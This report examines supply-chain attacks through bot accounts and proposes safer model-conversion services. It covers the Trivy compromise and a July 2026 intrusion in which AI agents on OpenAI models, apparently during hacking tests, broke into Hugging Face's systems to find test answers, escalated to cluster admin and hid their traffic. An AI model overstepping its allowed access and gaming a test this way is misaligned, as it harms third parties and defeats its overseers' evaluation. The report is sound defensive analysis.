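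It is also uncertain how the attacker got back in. A timeline of the incident, ramimac (2026), lists as unresolved whether the attacker entered through aqua-bot or took its credentials later. The bot's role after that is much clearer. Aqua Security, the victim, states in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the compromised bot account started the process that published a malicious version of Trivy.

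### The altered versions of March 19

At about 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attacker gave Trivy a new version number, 0.69.4, which pointed to altered build instructions. Aqua Security's release system then built the malicious version and sent it to the usual download sites. The attacker also moved the tags of two Trivy actions to malicious code.

| Component | What the attacker changed | Available for about |
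|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | A new release | 3 hours |
| trivy-action | 76 of 77 version tags | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | All 7 version tags | 4 hours |

The altered actions copied the user's secrets first and then ran the real Trivy code, so a workflow seemed to finish normally. The attacker copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the original changes to make the project's history look genuine.

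One tag of trivy-action, 0.35.0, was unaffected. GitHub attributes this to a setting, enabled two weeks earlier, that prevents changes to published releases. Aqua Security gives the same reason in one place, but elsewhere suggests that the attacker didn't change the tag because it already pointed to the code they were copying. If so, the attacker never tested the setting on that tag.

On March 22, the attacker used separately stolen login details to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded the affected versions since March 19 that their secrets might have been stolen.

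### How people noticed

The February attack was obvious because the attacker vandalized the front page. In March, the first signs came from software that monitors what programs do. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) describes how StepSecurity's monitoring tool recorded workflows connecting to an internet address they had never contacted before. The address imitated Aqua Security's name with two letters swapped. StepSecurity sells this tool, but it publishes the records for open-source projects, so outsiders can check them. BoostSecurity's monitoring also flagged aqua-bot on the day of the attack, because service accounts do not normally delete tags and publish many releases within minutes.

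The attacker also used aqua-bot to slow the response by deleting an online discussion in which users were sharing evidence about the new attack. After someone opened a replacement, spam accounts buried it in generic praise. ramimac counted 96 of these accounts posting within about 30 seconds.

Aqua Security says it had identified and contained the attack by 20:38 UTC, but it had contained only part of it. The malicious trivy-action tags stayed available until 05:40 the next morning, according to GitHub. StepSecurity had meanwhile publicly reported that the action was still compromised.

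### What Trivy's users lost

Proulx counted more than 10,000 workflows that referred to trivy-action. As with tj-actions, these workflows were exposed but not necessarily harmed. According to a summary on daily.dev, StepSecurity checked 767 public repositories and found that 45, about 6 percent, had run the malicious code. In five of those, the code had access to secrets the owners had added, such as cloud keys. Sharma explains that the code could take only the secrets a workflow had loaded, not everything an organization had stored.

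The damage to a single victim could still be serious. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, reported that the European Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. The attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts the same day, March 19. They copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the text of some emails. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients, 42 of them within the Commission. The Commission's security staff noticed the intrusion on March 24, and a criminal group published the data four days later.

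CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy, based on the timing, the kind of key taken and the version in use. It found no sign that they had altered any website or moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts.

The total number of victims is less certain. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 1,000 affected business environments. It also reports that the campaign spread to LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracked the campaign, names the company Mercor AI as the first victim to come forward.

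### Comparison with SFconvertbot

In every case, a program that ran outside code could access the bot's token. The code came from a model file for SFconvertbot, from a pull request for PyTorch and Trivy, and probably from a third-party action for tj-actions. The bots differed in what they were allowed to change.

| Bot | Access | Research or attack | Lifetime of the token | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
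| SFconvertbot | Proposals only, as far as is known | Research; nobody took the token | Expiry date not public | None |
| PyTorch's bots | Direct changes, or approval of each other's changes | Research | Outlasted single jobs; expiry date not public | None beyond a renamed release |
| tj-actions' bot | Direct changes | Attack | Worked until the maintainers revoked it | Dozens of repositories leaked secrets |
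| aqua-bot | Direct changes in many repositories | Attack | First token probably canceled on February 28, 2026; the attacker regained access | At least 45 public repositories ran malicious code; theft of European Commission data |

Both real attacks in the table used stolen accounts that could change a published version directly, which is consistent with harm coming fastest from that kind of access. No known attack used a stolen bot account that could only make proposals, so the table gives no basis for estimating how much slower one would have been. In PyTorch's case, direct access did not lead to harm because the people who held it were researchers.

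### Direct changes and proposals on the same afternoon

The Trivy attack allows a better comparison because it produced both direct changes and pull requests within the same few hours. The moved tags took effect immediately. At 18:30 UTC, aqua-bot opened two pull requests that would have made 0.69.4 the standard version, one in trivy-action and one in Trivy's package for server clusters. Maintainers closed both without merging them, the second after 3 hours and 20 minutes. The need for a merge prevented harm in this case, although the maintainers had by then learned of the attack.

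A proposal to Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, moved faster. Proulx found that Homebrew's own version-update bot proposed Trivy 0.69.4 at 18:05 and that Homebrew merged the proposal 91 minutes later. Homebrew's users were safe only because Homebrew builds Trivy from source code and the attacker had inserted the malicious code during Aqua Security's own build. Proulx initially believed that Homebrew had distributed the malicious version, but later corrected the report.

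At k8gb, an open-source networking project, the malicious code ran without being merged. Renovate, an automatic update service, opened a pull request to update trivy-action to a version containing the attacker's code. The pull request identified that version by its exact commit instead of a movable tag. Opening the pull request started k8gb's tests, which ran the action, and the action contacted the attacker's server.

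The rule therefore holds for the moved tags but not in general. A proposed change is slow to take effect only if a careful person has to review it first. A project that merges routine updates quickly gains an hour or two before the change takes effect, and a project whose software runs proposed code immediately gains no time. Hugging Face had similarly let the transformers library load converted models that no owner had merged.

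The rule also describes only the last stage of an attack. The tj-actions attackers began about four months before they altered changed-files. At Aqua Security, 20 days passed between the first theft and the malicious releases. During those periods the attackers had some access but had not yet reached most of their victims, and replacing all the stolen credentials could have stopped them.

The number of repositories a bot could change was also a poor guide to the damage. The tokens from PyTorch gave access to more than 93 repositories, but nobody was harmed. The tj-actions attacker changed only one repository and exposed thousands of projects.

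## July 2026: the break-in through Hugging Face's dataset workers

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems by uploading datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability, and they were looking for the test's answers. They got in through a service that, like the model conversion service, opens strangers' files, converts them to another format, and uses an official bot account to put the results in the owners' repositories. The agents didn't need to impersonate a bot, because the machines that opened the files also held keys to Hugging Face's own systems.

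### How Hugging Face processes datasets

A dataset's page on the hub has a table where visitors can browse, search and filter the rows. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the company makes this fast by converting the first 5 gigabytes of each dataset to Parquet, a format that stores data column by column. Programs called workers do this on the company's servers. The service also prepares answers before users request them and keeps them in a database, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation*. A worker may therefore open a stranger's files even if nobody has asked for a conversion.

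According to *Parquet at HuggingFace*, a page in a developer's portfolio, Hugging Face decided in 2022 to convert every dataset to Parquet. A developer called severo added the Parquet worker that November. Hugging Face's record of the change describes an early bug. Whenever the worker saved a converted copy, the hub reported that the dataset had changed, which started another conversion.

The dataset team uses the bot account, parquet-converter, to push Parquet files to dataset repositories, according to its profile, Hugging Face's *Parquet-converter (BOT)*. One copy of the profile lists three datasets that the bot had updated less than a minute earlier. The bot's standard notice to owners, parquet-converter's *[bot] Conversion to Parquet*, lists the converted copy's location as refs/convert/parquet, a branch separate from the main version.

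If an owner's files are already in Parquet, the branch normally contains links to them. But the service makes new files if the originals store their rows in blocks too large for quick viewing, according to a reply in the forum thread *Parquet-bot converted a parquet file into a bigger parquet chunk*. The owner who started the thread had found two new branches on one dataset.

Parquet-converter writes to its branch without asking the owner, whereas SFconvertbot, as far as is known, could only propose files. The owner's main version stays the same, but the table on the dataset's page uses the converted copy, which other people's programs can also download. Someone who controlled the bot could in principle show visitors false data without changing the owner's original files.

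Hugging Face already knew that processing strangers' datasets was risky. Some datasets come with a loading script, the uploader's Python code for reading the data. In the forum thread *Enabling dataset viewer by coexistence of loading script and parquet files*, a user noted that Hugging Face had disabled the table for these datasets for security reasons. The user asked whether owners could restore it by adding their own Parquet files to the bot's branch, and was told no. This precaution covered files that openly contained code, but the agents found flaws in how the workers read other kinds of files.

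### Two flaws in the dataset loader

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew which models were involved. On July 27, it published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI released a technical report in August, based on its own records.

Both flaws were in the loader, the part of a worker that reads a dataset's description and opens the files it lists.

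The first flaw exposed files on the worker. HDF5, a format for scientific data, lets one file refer to numbers stored in another. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* explains that this is a documented feature, useful when people trust the files, and that exploiting it ran none of the attacker's code. An agent uploaded an HDF5 file that referred to files on the worker, including the list of environment variables, which contained the worker's passwords and keys. The worker read these files as rows of data, and Hugging Face's public interface returned them.

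According to OpenAI's record, the agent uploaded the file at 04:35 UTC on July 11 and had the worker's secrets three minutes later.

The agents had earlier tried to make the worker fetch data from forbidden internet addresses, but Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses stopped every attempt. The list applied only to remote addresses, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026) by Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials. The loader had no such restriction on files on the worker's own disk.

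The second flaw let the agents run code. The loader treated part of a dataset's description as a template, which is text with blanks for a program to fill in. The template system, Jinja2, can also evaluate expressions inside the blanks, and the loader did not restrict what those expressions could do. An agent could therefore put an instruction where an ordinary value belonged. According to OpenAI, an agent first ran a command this way at 16:07 UTC on July 11, more than 11 hours after the first theft of secrets.

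Hugging Face's first announcement described both flaws as ways to run code, which the later timeline corrected. The correction matters for protecting conversion services because a converter that never runs a stranger's code can still leak its token if a stranger can choose which files it opens.

### From one worker to the internal systems

Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals.

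| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Preparing on machines outside Hugging Face |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Entering the workers and spreading to other systems |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. They ran code on 41 dataset workers, according to OpenAI. The workers were part of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs in containers under shared management. The agents moved outward from the first worker in roughly this order:

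1. The first worker's environment variables contained cloud keys and a permanent password for an internal database.
2. Code on a worker could ask the cloud provider for the credentials of the machine underneath it. Cloud machines offer these to their own software, but a worker that handles uploads had no need for them.
3. Using the machine's identity, the agents obtained tokens for a more powerful program on the cluster. They then started a container with full control of the machine.
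4. They read the secrets stored in the cluster, including a single object that held 136 keys.
5. One of those keys admitted the agents' own machines to the company's private network. Another belonged to a connector, a program that gave access to several clusters, and it made the agents administrators of two clusters within one second.

noze puts the last step at 22:43 UTC on July 11, less than seven hours after the first command in OpenAI's record. Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential for every cluster and bound it to the highest level of access. Delinea quotes the company's own conclusion that one stolen credential was "cluster-admin everywhere".

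The large number of actions is a poor measure of how difficult the break-in was. Delinea counts 271 actions, about 1.5 percent of the total, in the phases that reached the internal systems. Most of the others failed or produced nothing useful. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's view that a capable human attacker could have used the same weaknesses, which it lists as unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud credentials, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The agents' advantage was that they could try thousands of paths.

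The agents also used the hub to control the workers. Their program on each worker fetched instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. Blocking the workers' access to the rest of the internet would not have closed this channel, because the workers have to reach the hub to do their job. The model conversion service also has to reach the hub, so blocking its other internet access would leave the same channel open.

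Several security tools detected the activity, and Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring correctly linked their signals. But the system rated the alert's severity too low to call the staff on duty. The company cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13, after the weekend of July 11 and 12.

### What the agents read

According to the timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest that they were related to the test's challenges and solutions. The agents also read technical records of searches in the dataset service. Hugging Face found that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

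An earlier version, preserved by skybrian-links, stated flatly that the five datasets held the solutions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the more cautious wording to July 30. It also points out that the count of five covers only customer content and is easily mistaken for the full extent of the break-in. The agents also read an internal database, many credentials and private source code, and OpenAI reports that they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

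According to OpenAI's report, the private data included a 731-megabyte file that the agents downloaded from a user's account and a 16-megabyte archive that they encrypted and uploaded in five parts to a public dataset. Both files came from CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, and may belong to the five datasets that Hugging Face counted.

### What the agents changed

Hugging Face's first announcement said it had "found no evidence" of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The second claim is stronger because it rests on a direct check. According to noze, the packages and images matched their expected hashes. A company can check its own software this way because it knows what it meant to publish, but this is much harder to do for millions of repositories that their owners change all the time.

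Hugging Face also reviewed the internal database's records and found that the agents had neither written to it nor copied it in bulk.

The agents did make changes elsewhere, creating repositories on the hub and uploading malicious datasets and stolen data. OpenAI describes one of the public datasets the agents used to store stolen data as "repurposed", which may mean it already existed and belonged to someone else. If so, the agents altered at least one user's dataset, but only to store files there.

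The agents also briefly changed Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that on July 13 they modified a private source repository, opened a draft pull request, and started the automated tests in order to contact an outside machine. The pull request was never merged, and its branch no longer exists. However, according to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes, branches or altered workflows. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* states the finding more narrowly, as no unauthorized change that shipped. This version fits both accounts, because the agents' change was never released.

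### Which credentials allowed writing

Hugging Face's findings about tampering describe what the agents did, not everything they could have done. The agents held several credentials that allowed changes.

| Credential | What it could change | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' access tokens | Repositories that those users could change | Confirmed that the tokens allowed writing and shared them |
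| Key to an app on GitHub | Hugging Face's private source code | Made the change that was never merged |
| Cluster credentials | Programs running on the clusters | Started containers of their own |
| Key for signing identity tokens | Unclear | Forged tokens and read private data |
| Cloud credentials of a worker's machine | Nothing, in the attempts Hugging Face reviewed | Tested what they could change |

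On July 10, an agent found the 14 users' tokens in a public dataset, where anyone could have copied them. The tokens did not come from the break-in. In the repositories those users could change, the tokens were more powerful than SFconvertbot's, because whoever held them could alter the main version without waiting for a merge. The number of repositories is not public. They could be 14 people's small experiments, or they could include a company's popular models if one of the users worked there.

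The signing key was potentially the most dangerous of the stolen credentials because a thief could use it to create new tokens that Hugging Face's systems would accept as genuine. A stolen token carries only the rights of one account until somebody revokes it. Delinea, working from the July timeline, reports that the forged tokens had read only the agents' own private datasets, but according to OpenAI's later report, the agents also used a forged token to download the 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Both reports describe only reading. If the key could also have approved uploads, the agents could have reached far more repositories than the 14 tokens allowed.

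Some access controls blocked the agents without anyone having to notice the attack in time. The agents obtained passwords for production databases but could not connect to the hub's main database, which accepted connections only from approved addresses on a private link. Hugging Face's systems also denied 84 operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys. The cloud provider's rules blocked every change the agents requested with the machine's credentials, although Delinea notes that the destructive requests were in a test mode and would have changed nothing even if allowed.

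### Did the agents have the Parquet bot's token?

Neither company has publicly named parquet-converter's token among the stolen credentials. But the dataset service writes the converted copies itself, so some part of it must have a credential that can change the refs/convert/parquet branch of many datasets. If any of the 41 compromised workers uploaded these copies, the agents could probably have read that credential or used it from inside the worker.

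The agents might not have needed the token. Anyone who runs code on a worker that converts datasets can change the rows before the worker saves them, and the bot would then upload the altered copy under its own name. HiddenLayer described the same kind of attack on models in 2024.

There is no evidence that the agents did this, and it would not have helped them find the answers to a test. An attacker who wanted to spread false data would have had more reason to try. People who train models on Parquet copies could have received altered examples, and the dataset owners would have seen nothing wrong in their own files.

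Checking for such tampering is easier than checking SFconvertbot's old conversions because the original dataset is normally still in the main version. Hugging Face can convert it again on a clean machine and compare the rows, and could start with the copies its workers made between July 11 and 13. The company has not published the results of such a comparison. It reported that no other datasets were affected, but did not say whether that finding covered the converted copies.

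### Hugging Face's remedies

Hugging Face listed its first repairs on July 16 and added more on July 27. The table combines the July 16 announcement with Delinea's account of the later list.

| Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The loader disclosed files and ran code | Closed the paths that the agents used |
| Workers could obtain the credentials of the machine underneath | Blocked this for all programs on the clusters |
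| A container could take full control of its machine | Added stricter rules on which containers may start |
| Stolen credentials stayed valid for a long time | Replaced all credentials used by its infrastructure, even on clusters the agents never accessed |
| Programs relied on stored keys | Moved more of them to workload identity |
| One connector credential opened several clusters | Shut down the connector and began rebuilding it |
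| Stolen credentials worked from outside machines | Tightened checks on where requests come from |
| The agents might have left something behind | Rebuilt the compromised machines and a core cluster |
| The alert did not reach the staff on duty | Changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes, on any day |

The company also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement, and advised all users to replace their access tokens. That advice made sense even for users whose data the agents had not touched, because the company had not finished its assessment.

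Closing the two flaws in the loader was necessary, but it protects only against those flaws. Reading datasets involves many pieces of software besides HDF5 and Jinja2, and another could have a similar problem. The other remedies will probably matter more in the long run because they limit what an attacker can reach from a compromised worker. If Hugging Face had blocked access to the machine's credentials before July, the agents could still have read the worker's own secrets, but they would have needed a different route to the rest of the cluster.

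Workload identity gives a program short-lived credentials tied to the place where it runs, so the program does not need to store a permanent key. A thief who copies the credentials has less time to use them. Workload identity offers less protection while an attacker is still running code on the worker, because that code can request the same credentials as the worker. None of the remedies in the announcement or in Delinea's account separates the program that opens uploaded datasets from the one that writes converted copies to repositories.

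Replacing the credentials was a large job because Hugging Face could not be sure which ones the agents had read. The agents had encoded much of their traffic to hide it, and the first automated scan missed about three quarters of the stolen secrets. Delinea sells an alternative to permanent credentials, so it has a commercial interest in stressing how much work this took, but Hugging Face's decision to replace keys even on untouched clusters suggests that the job was large.

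### Comparison with the 2024 demonstration

The break-in followed the pattern HiddenLayer had demonstrated on the model conversion service in February 2024. A stranger uploaded a file, a program on Hugging Face's servers opened it, and that program had access to credentials the stranger could use. In both cases, part of the danger came from a documented feature of a file format, since pickle can call functions and HDF5 can refer to other files.

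The conversion service ran in a Space, and someone who stole SFconvertbot's token would still have needed repository owners to merge malicious files. The dataset workers, by contrast, ran in the company's production cluster, where the credentials gave access to internal systems without any owner's approval.

Hugging Face had assured users of the conversion service that it was equipped to handle malicious files. This was only partly true of the dataset workers, because an uploaded file led to administrator access on the company's clusters.

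There is no sign that the agents used SFconvertbot or the model conversion service. The 2024 fix to the conversion script could not have prevented the break-in, because it restricted how one program loaded PyTorch files, and the dataset workers read different formats with different software.

The break-in may nevertheless have made SFconvertbot more secure. If the bot's token was among the infrastructure credentials the company replaced in July 2026, any copy stolen before then no longer works.

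## Building conversion bots that cannot compromise many repositories at once

A conversion service has to open strangers' files and propose changes to other people's repositories. In 2024 one program did both jobs, so code in a malicious file ran with access to the bot's token. Security engineers avoid this with privilege separation, splitting a program so that the part handling untrusted input holds no credentials. Malicious code may still run there, but it can steal much less.

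Suppose someone requests a conversion of a public image model whose repository holds a 400-megabyte file called pytorch_model.bin. A safer service could divide the work among three programs:

1. A fetcher downloads the file without opening it.
2. A converter opens the file in a new container that has no credentials and no network connection, and returns a safetensors file.
3. A submitter checks the safetensors file and opens the pull request.

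### Fetching and converting

The fetcher records the repository's exact version and computes a hash of the PyTorch file. It needs network access but no token, because the model is public. It also downloads the model's settings file, config.json, which the March 2026 conversion script on Hugging Face uses to determine which duplicate tensor names to drop. The fetcher copies both files into the container.

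The converter loads the PyTorch file with weights-only loading, but the design does not depend on that restriction. The container holds no bot token, and malicious code that gets past the restriction cannot contact an outside address the way HiddenLayer's test file did. The service deletes the container after each conversion, so a function replaced by malicious code cannot affect the next person's model.

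The network block has to cover the hub and the internal address from which cloud machines obtain credentials, since the agents in the July 2026 break-in used both. Containers share the core of the operating system with the host machine, so a flaw in that core could let code escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is harder to escape, but it is usually slower to start. Either way, the host machine should hold no valuable credentials.

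Isolation also lets a service try to convert files that weights-only loading refuses, by opening them with the ordinary pickle reader inside the isolated container. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that weights-only loading would refuse a model in 219 of them, or 15.4 percent. The service still could not convert every refused model, because some contain custom Python objects that safetensors cannot store.

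Malicious code in the container can still disable the script's checks and return altered weights, but only for the model that contained it. An attacker gains little by doing this to their own model, since they could upload altered weights there anyway. The people at risk are owners who have unknowingly published somebody else's malicious file, and users who assume the safetensors version is a faithful copy.

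### Checking the returned file

The submitter treats the converter's output as untrusted and can check its layout with arithmetic, without running anything in the file. Each tensor must take up as many bytes as its shape and number type require, and the tensors must follow one another without gaps. If the header is N bytes long and the last tensor ends at position L in the data, the file must be exactly 8 + N + L bytes, and a longer file contains hidden extra data.

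The audit by Dahlgren and colleagues showed that these checks are easy to get wrong. The safetensors library missed extra data at the end of a file, and very large values could overflow its size calculation. Most programs that read JSON also accept a header that lists the same tensor name twice. Some keep the earlier entry and others the later one, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. The submitter should reject headers with duplicate names. An up-to-date safetensors library should already do much of this checking.

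The submitter also chooses the target repository, the file name and the text of the pull request, so a compromised converter cannot send its result to someone else's repository or add a second file containing Python code.

These checks cannot show whether the numbers are right. The submitter also becomes the program most worth attacking, because it handles a file from the container and has permission to open pull requests. But reading a short header is much simpler than interpreting a pickle file, which leaves less room for mistakes.

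### Limiting the token

Ideally, the submitter would receive a token that can open one pull request in one repository and expires within minutes. Someone who stole it could open only one malicious pull request, whereas the 2024 token would have worked across the hub. Hugging Face's public documentation does not describe such a token for bots that work on other users' repositories.

The closest product is Trusted Publishers, which Hugging Face announced on June 8, 2026, in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*. It is for automated build systems such as GitHub Actions. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the build system sends a signed statement identifying the running job, and the hub returns a token that works on one repository for 60 minutes, so nobody has to store a permanent secret. PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, has a similar system whose tokens last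 15 minutes.

Trusted Publishers does not suit a bot that offers unrequested conversions. Someone with write permission has to set it up for each repository, which rules out the many repositories whose owners never respond. Its token also allows direct changes to the repository, while SFconvertbot, as far as is known, could only propose them. Trusted Publishers better suits owners who want to convert models in their own build systems.

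A fine-grained token is another option. StackOne's *User access token*, a guide to connecting software to Hugging Face, lists opening pull requests on external repositories as a separate permission from writing to your own. A submitter with only the pull request permission could not overwrite files or read private models, but a thief could still use its token to open pull requests across the hub until somebody revoked it.

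Hugging Face runs the hub, so it could create the missing kind of token for its own bot. The system that issues the tokens would need strong protection, because anyone who controlled it could create as many as they liked. Even if tokens expired quickly, an attacker who controlled the submitter could also request a new one for each job.

A daily limit on the bot's pull requests would slow both attackers, provided the hub enforces it. At 100 a day, a thief would need almost a year to reach the 35,094 repositories that Casey and colleagues counted. The bot seems to need only about 10 a day at its recent rate.

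### Converting the model a second time

Someone else can detect altered numbers by converting the same original file and comparing the results. In the example, a second converter receives the 400-megabyte file with the same hash and produces its own safetensors file. A small program then compares the two outputs one tensor at a time. It never opens the pickle file, so the pickle's code cannot interfere with the comparison.

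The second converter should use different software from the first. If both used PyTorch's restricted reader, a file that exploited a flaw in it could alter both results in the same way. The second converter could work out which raw numbers belong to which tensor without calling any function named in the file. *DITTO* follows pickle instructions in a similar way to scan models, representing risky operations symbolically instead of carrying them out.

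Both converters also need the same rule for choosing among duplicate tensor names. The comparison should use the stored bytes, because "not a number" (NaN) does not equal itself in floating-point arithmetic, so identical tensors containing it would appear to differ if compared as numbers.

Requiring an exact match is practical because conversion to safetensors copies the weights without rounding them. Checking conversions is harder for quantized models, which store weights in fewer bits to save memory. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) found that honest conversions of the same model to a popular quantized format could differ because of a compiler setting. A checker that allows for such differences can also miss an attacker's changes. In a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, their statistical test could miss about 2 million small, evenly scattered edits.

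Liu and Tsai also changed the numbers for a single token (a word or part of one) slightly, so that the model answered "hot" when asked for the opposite of hot. None of their three statistical tests detected the changes. A checker for safetensors conversions can avoid this problem by allowing no differences.

Checking a random sample of tensors would not be enough either. If the image model has 300 tensors and an attacker alters one, a program that compares 30 of them has only a 10 percent chance of finding the change. A full comparison needs little more than reading both files. The bot has recently made about 310 conversions a month. If every model were 400 megabytes, repeating those conversions would mean reading only another 124 gigabytes of originals each month.

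The output files need not be identical. Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced one published conversion from safetensors to another full-precision format, using the converter version the publisher had named. A newer version produced the same tensors but different metadata. Comparing only whole-file hashes would have wrongly suggested the weights had changed.

A matching result from a second converter shows that the new file is faithful to the original, but both converters will copy any backdoor the original already had.

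### Signing the result and recording its source

A digital signature lets people check that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key and hasn't changed since it was signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models. The signer lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the whole list. Eoin Wickens, a co-author, was one of the two researchers behind the 2024 demonstration.

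A signature from the conversion service would not have stopped that attack by itself. If an attacker had altered a model during conversion, the service would have put a valid signature on the altered file. Liu and Tsai make the same point about quantized models: a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file as easily as a clean one.

The service therefore also needs to record which input produced which output. For the image model, the signed record would include:

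- the repository and its exact version
- the hash of the PyTorch file
- the version and settings of the converter
- the hash of the safetensors file

The submitter and the operator of the second converter would each sign this record with their own key after the comparison succeeds. Neither key would enter a container that opens pickle files.

Established formats for such records already exist. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes in-toto, a system of signed statements for checking whether a file came from the expected steps. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes SLSA, a format for recording what a build system produced and the settings and components it used. The latter paper cautions that a valid record does not by itself prove a system safe.

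Liu and Tsai recommend that independent checkers record their results in a public log that accepts only additions, so nobody can quietly delete a report of a mismatch. The log would also expose some uses of a stolen signing key, because the key's real owner could see records they had not made.

The signature has to cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that signing only some files left others, such as templates and settings, open to attack. A conversion adds only the weights, so the record of the conversion cannot be used to verify the rest of the repository.

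### What model hubs support in 2026

NVIDIA uses the OMS format to sign each version of the models it publishes in its NGC catalog. When the format launched in 2025, HiddenLayer reported that Google was building a prototype for its model hub, Kaggle. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), people who download the signed models still have to arrange to check the signatures themselves.

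Hugging Face supports signatures on individual changes to a repository, which can help show who made a change. The menu on its July 2026 documentation page, *Single Sign-On (SSO)*, lists this feature, Trusted Publishers and several scanners, but nothing on signing models. Owners can still upload an OMS signature next to a model, because the format keeps the signature in a separate file.

Records of how a file was produced are rarer. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories offering models in the quantized format. By their rules, none recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the conversion. For 148 of them, the original weights and other necessary data were probably available, so the missing environment record was the only obstacle. A record for a safetensors conversion could be simpler because that conversion involves no rounding.

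### Merging on evidence instead of a name

Even the safest design fails if owners merge whatever SFconvertbot sends them. Hugging Face could show on each conversion's page whether both signed records match the proposed file and the PyTorch file now in the repository. If the owner has updated the PyTorch file since the conversion, its hash will no longer match the signed one, and the page can warn that the conversion is out of date.

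The hub should make this check automatically, because few owners will compare hashes themselves. It could also refuse to merge a conversion without valid records unless the owner overrides a warning. The transformers library could apply the same rule before loading an unmerged file, instead of checking the author's name.

With such a rule, a stolen bot token would give a thief little more power than an ordinary account. The thief could open a pull request under a familiar name but could not produce the two signatures. To get an altered file accepted, an attacker would have to fool both converters or steal both signing keys. Either would be easier if Hugging Face ran everything on one system, so an outside organization should operate the second converter.

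### A shared bot or each user's permission

Repository owners can recognize a shared bot, and Hugging Face can stop it by revoking one token, but the bot also gives an attacker a single valuable target. Alternatively, the service could open each pull request with the permission of the person requesting the conversion, as it did in its early form.

Instead of asking for a read or write token, an outside application can now request a narrower permission to open pull requests on a user's behalf, according to Hugging Face's documentation on signing in with Hugging Face. This permission also lets the application comment and close discussions as that user. To open pull requests on private repositories, the application also needs permission to read the user's personal repositories, which exposes more than a token limited to one model would.

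| Credential | What a thief could do with it | Who has to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bot's token, limited to pull requests | Send proposals across the hub | Hugging Face, once |
| User's permission to open pull requests | Send proposals and comments as that user | Each user |
| Trusted Publishers token | Change one repository for up to an hour | Someone with write permission on that repository |
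| User's ordinary write token | Change every repository that the user can change | Each user |

Using each person's permission spreads the risk only if the service protects everyone's tokens. An attacker who controlled the submitter could collect tokens as people used it, and Hugging Face would then have to find out whose tokens to revoke. Hugging Face lets anyone who finds a leaked token revoke it immediately, and one request can revoke several tokens. But the person making the request must have the tokens, and victims may not know that theirs have leaked.

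For public models, a shared bot with a narrow token and independent checks is the better choice because users don't have to hand over any credentials. Private models require the owner's permission anyway, so the service should accept a token that can read only that model, keep the token in the fetcher and delete it after the download. The owner can then download the converted model and upload it, so the service never needs write access.

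### How much scanning can help

The scanning that HiddenLayer recommends could reject a file containing a known attack before the converter opens it, and it could alert Hugging Face that someone was attacking the service. But researchers have repeatedly found ways around the scanners since 2025.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has had several such flaws. In December 2025, the security firm JFrog described three in *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*, one of them let an attacker mislead the scanner by giving a malicious pickle file a common PyTorch ending such as .bin, which is the ending the conversion service expects. OSV's *CVE-2026-53875*, published in June 2026, reports another way past PickleScan, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* describes a flaw that also affected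 Hugging Face's online scanner.

Scanning can also give false reassurance when the scanner does not support a file's format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested malicious files in Skops, a format for models made with a popular machine learning library. None of the hub's scanners supported Skops, yet Hugging Face labeled the files "Safe".

*DITTO* tested three leading scanners on seven files that other researchers had designed to avoid detection, and none of the scanners could examine any of them. It then introduced two new attacks that changed a table Python uses to look up functions. Protect AI's ModelScan examined both files and reported neither. PickleScan flagged both, but only because they used an unfamiliar function.

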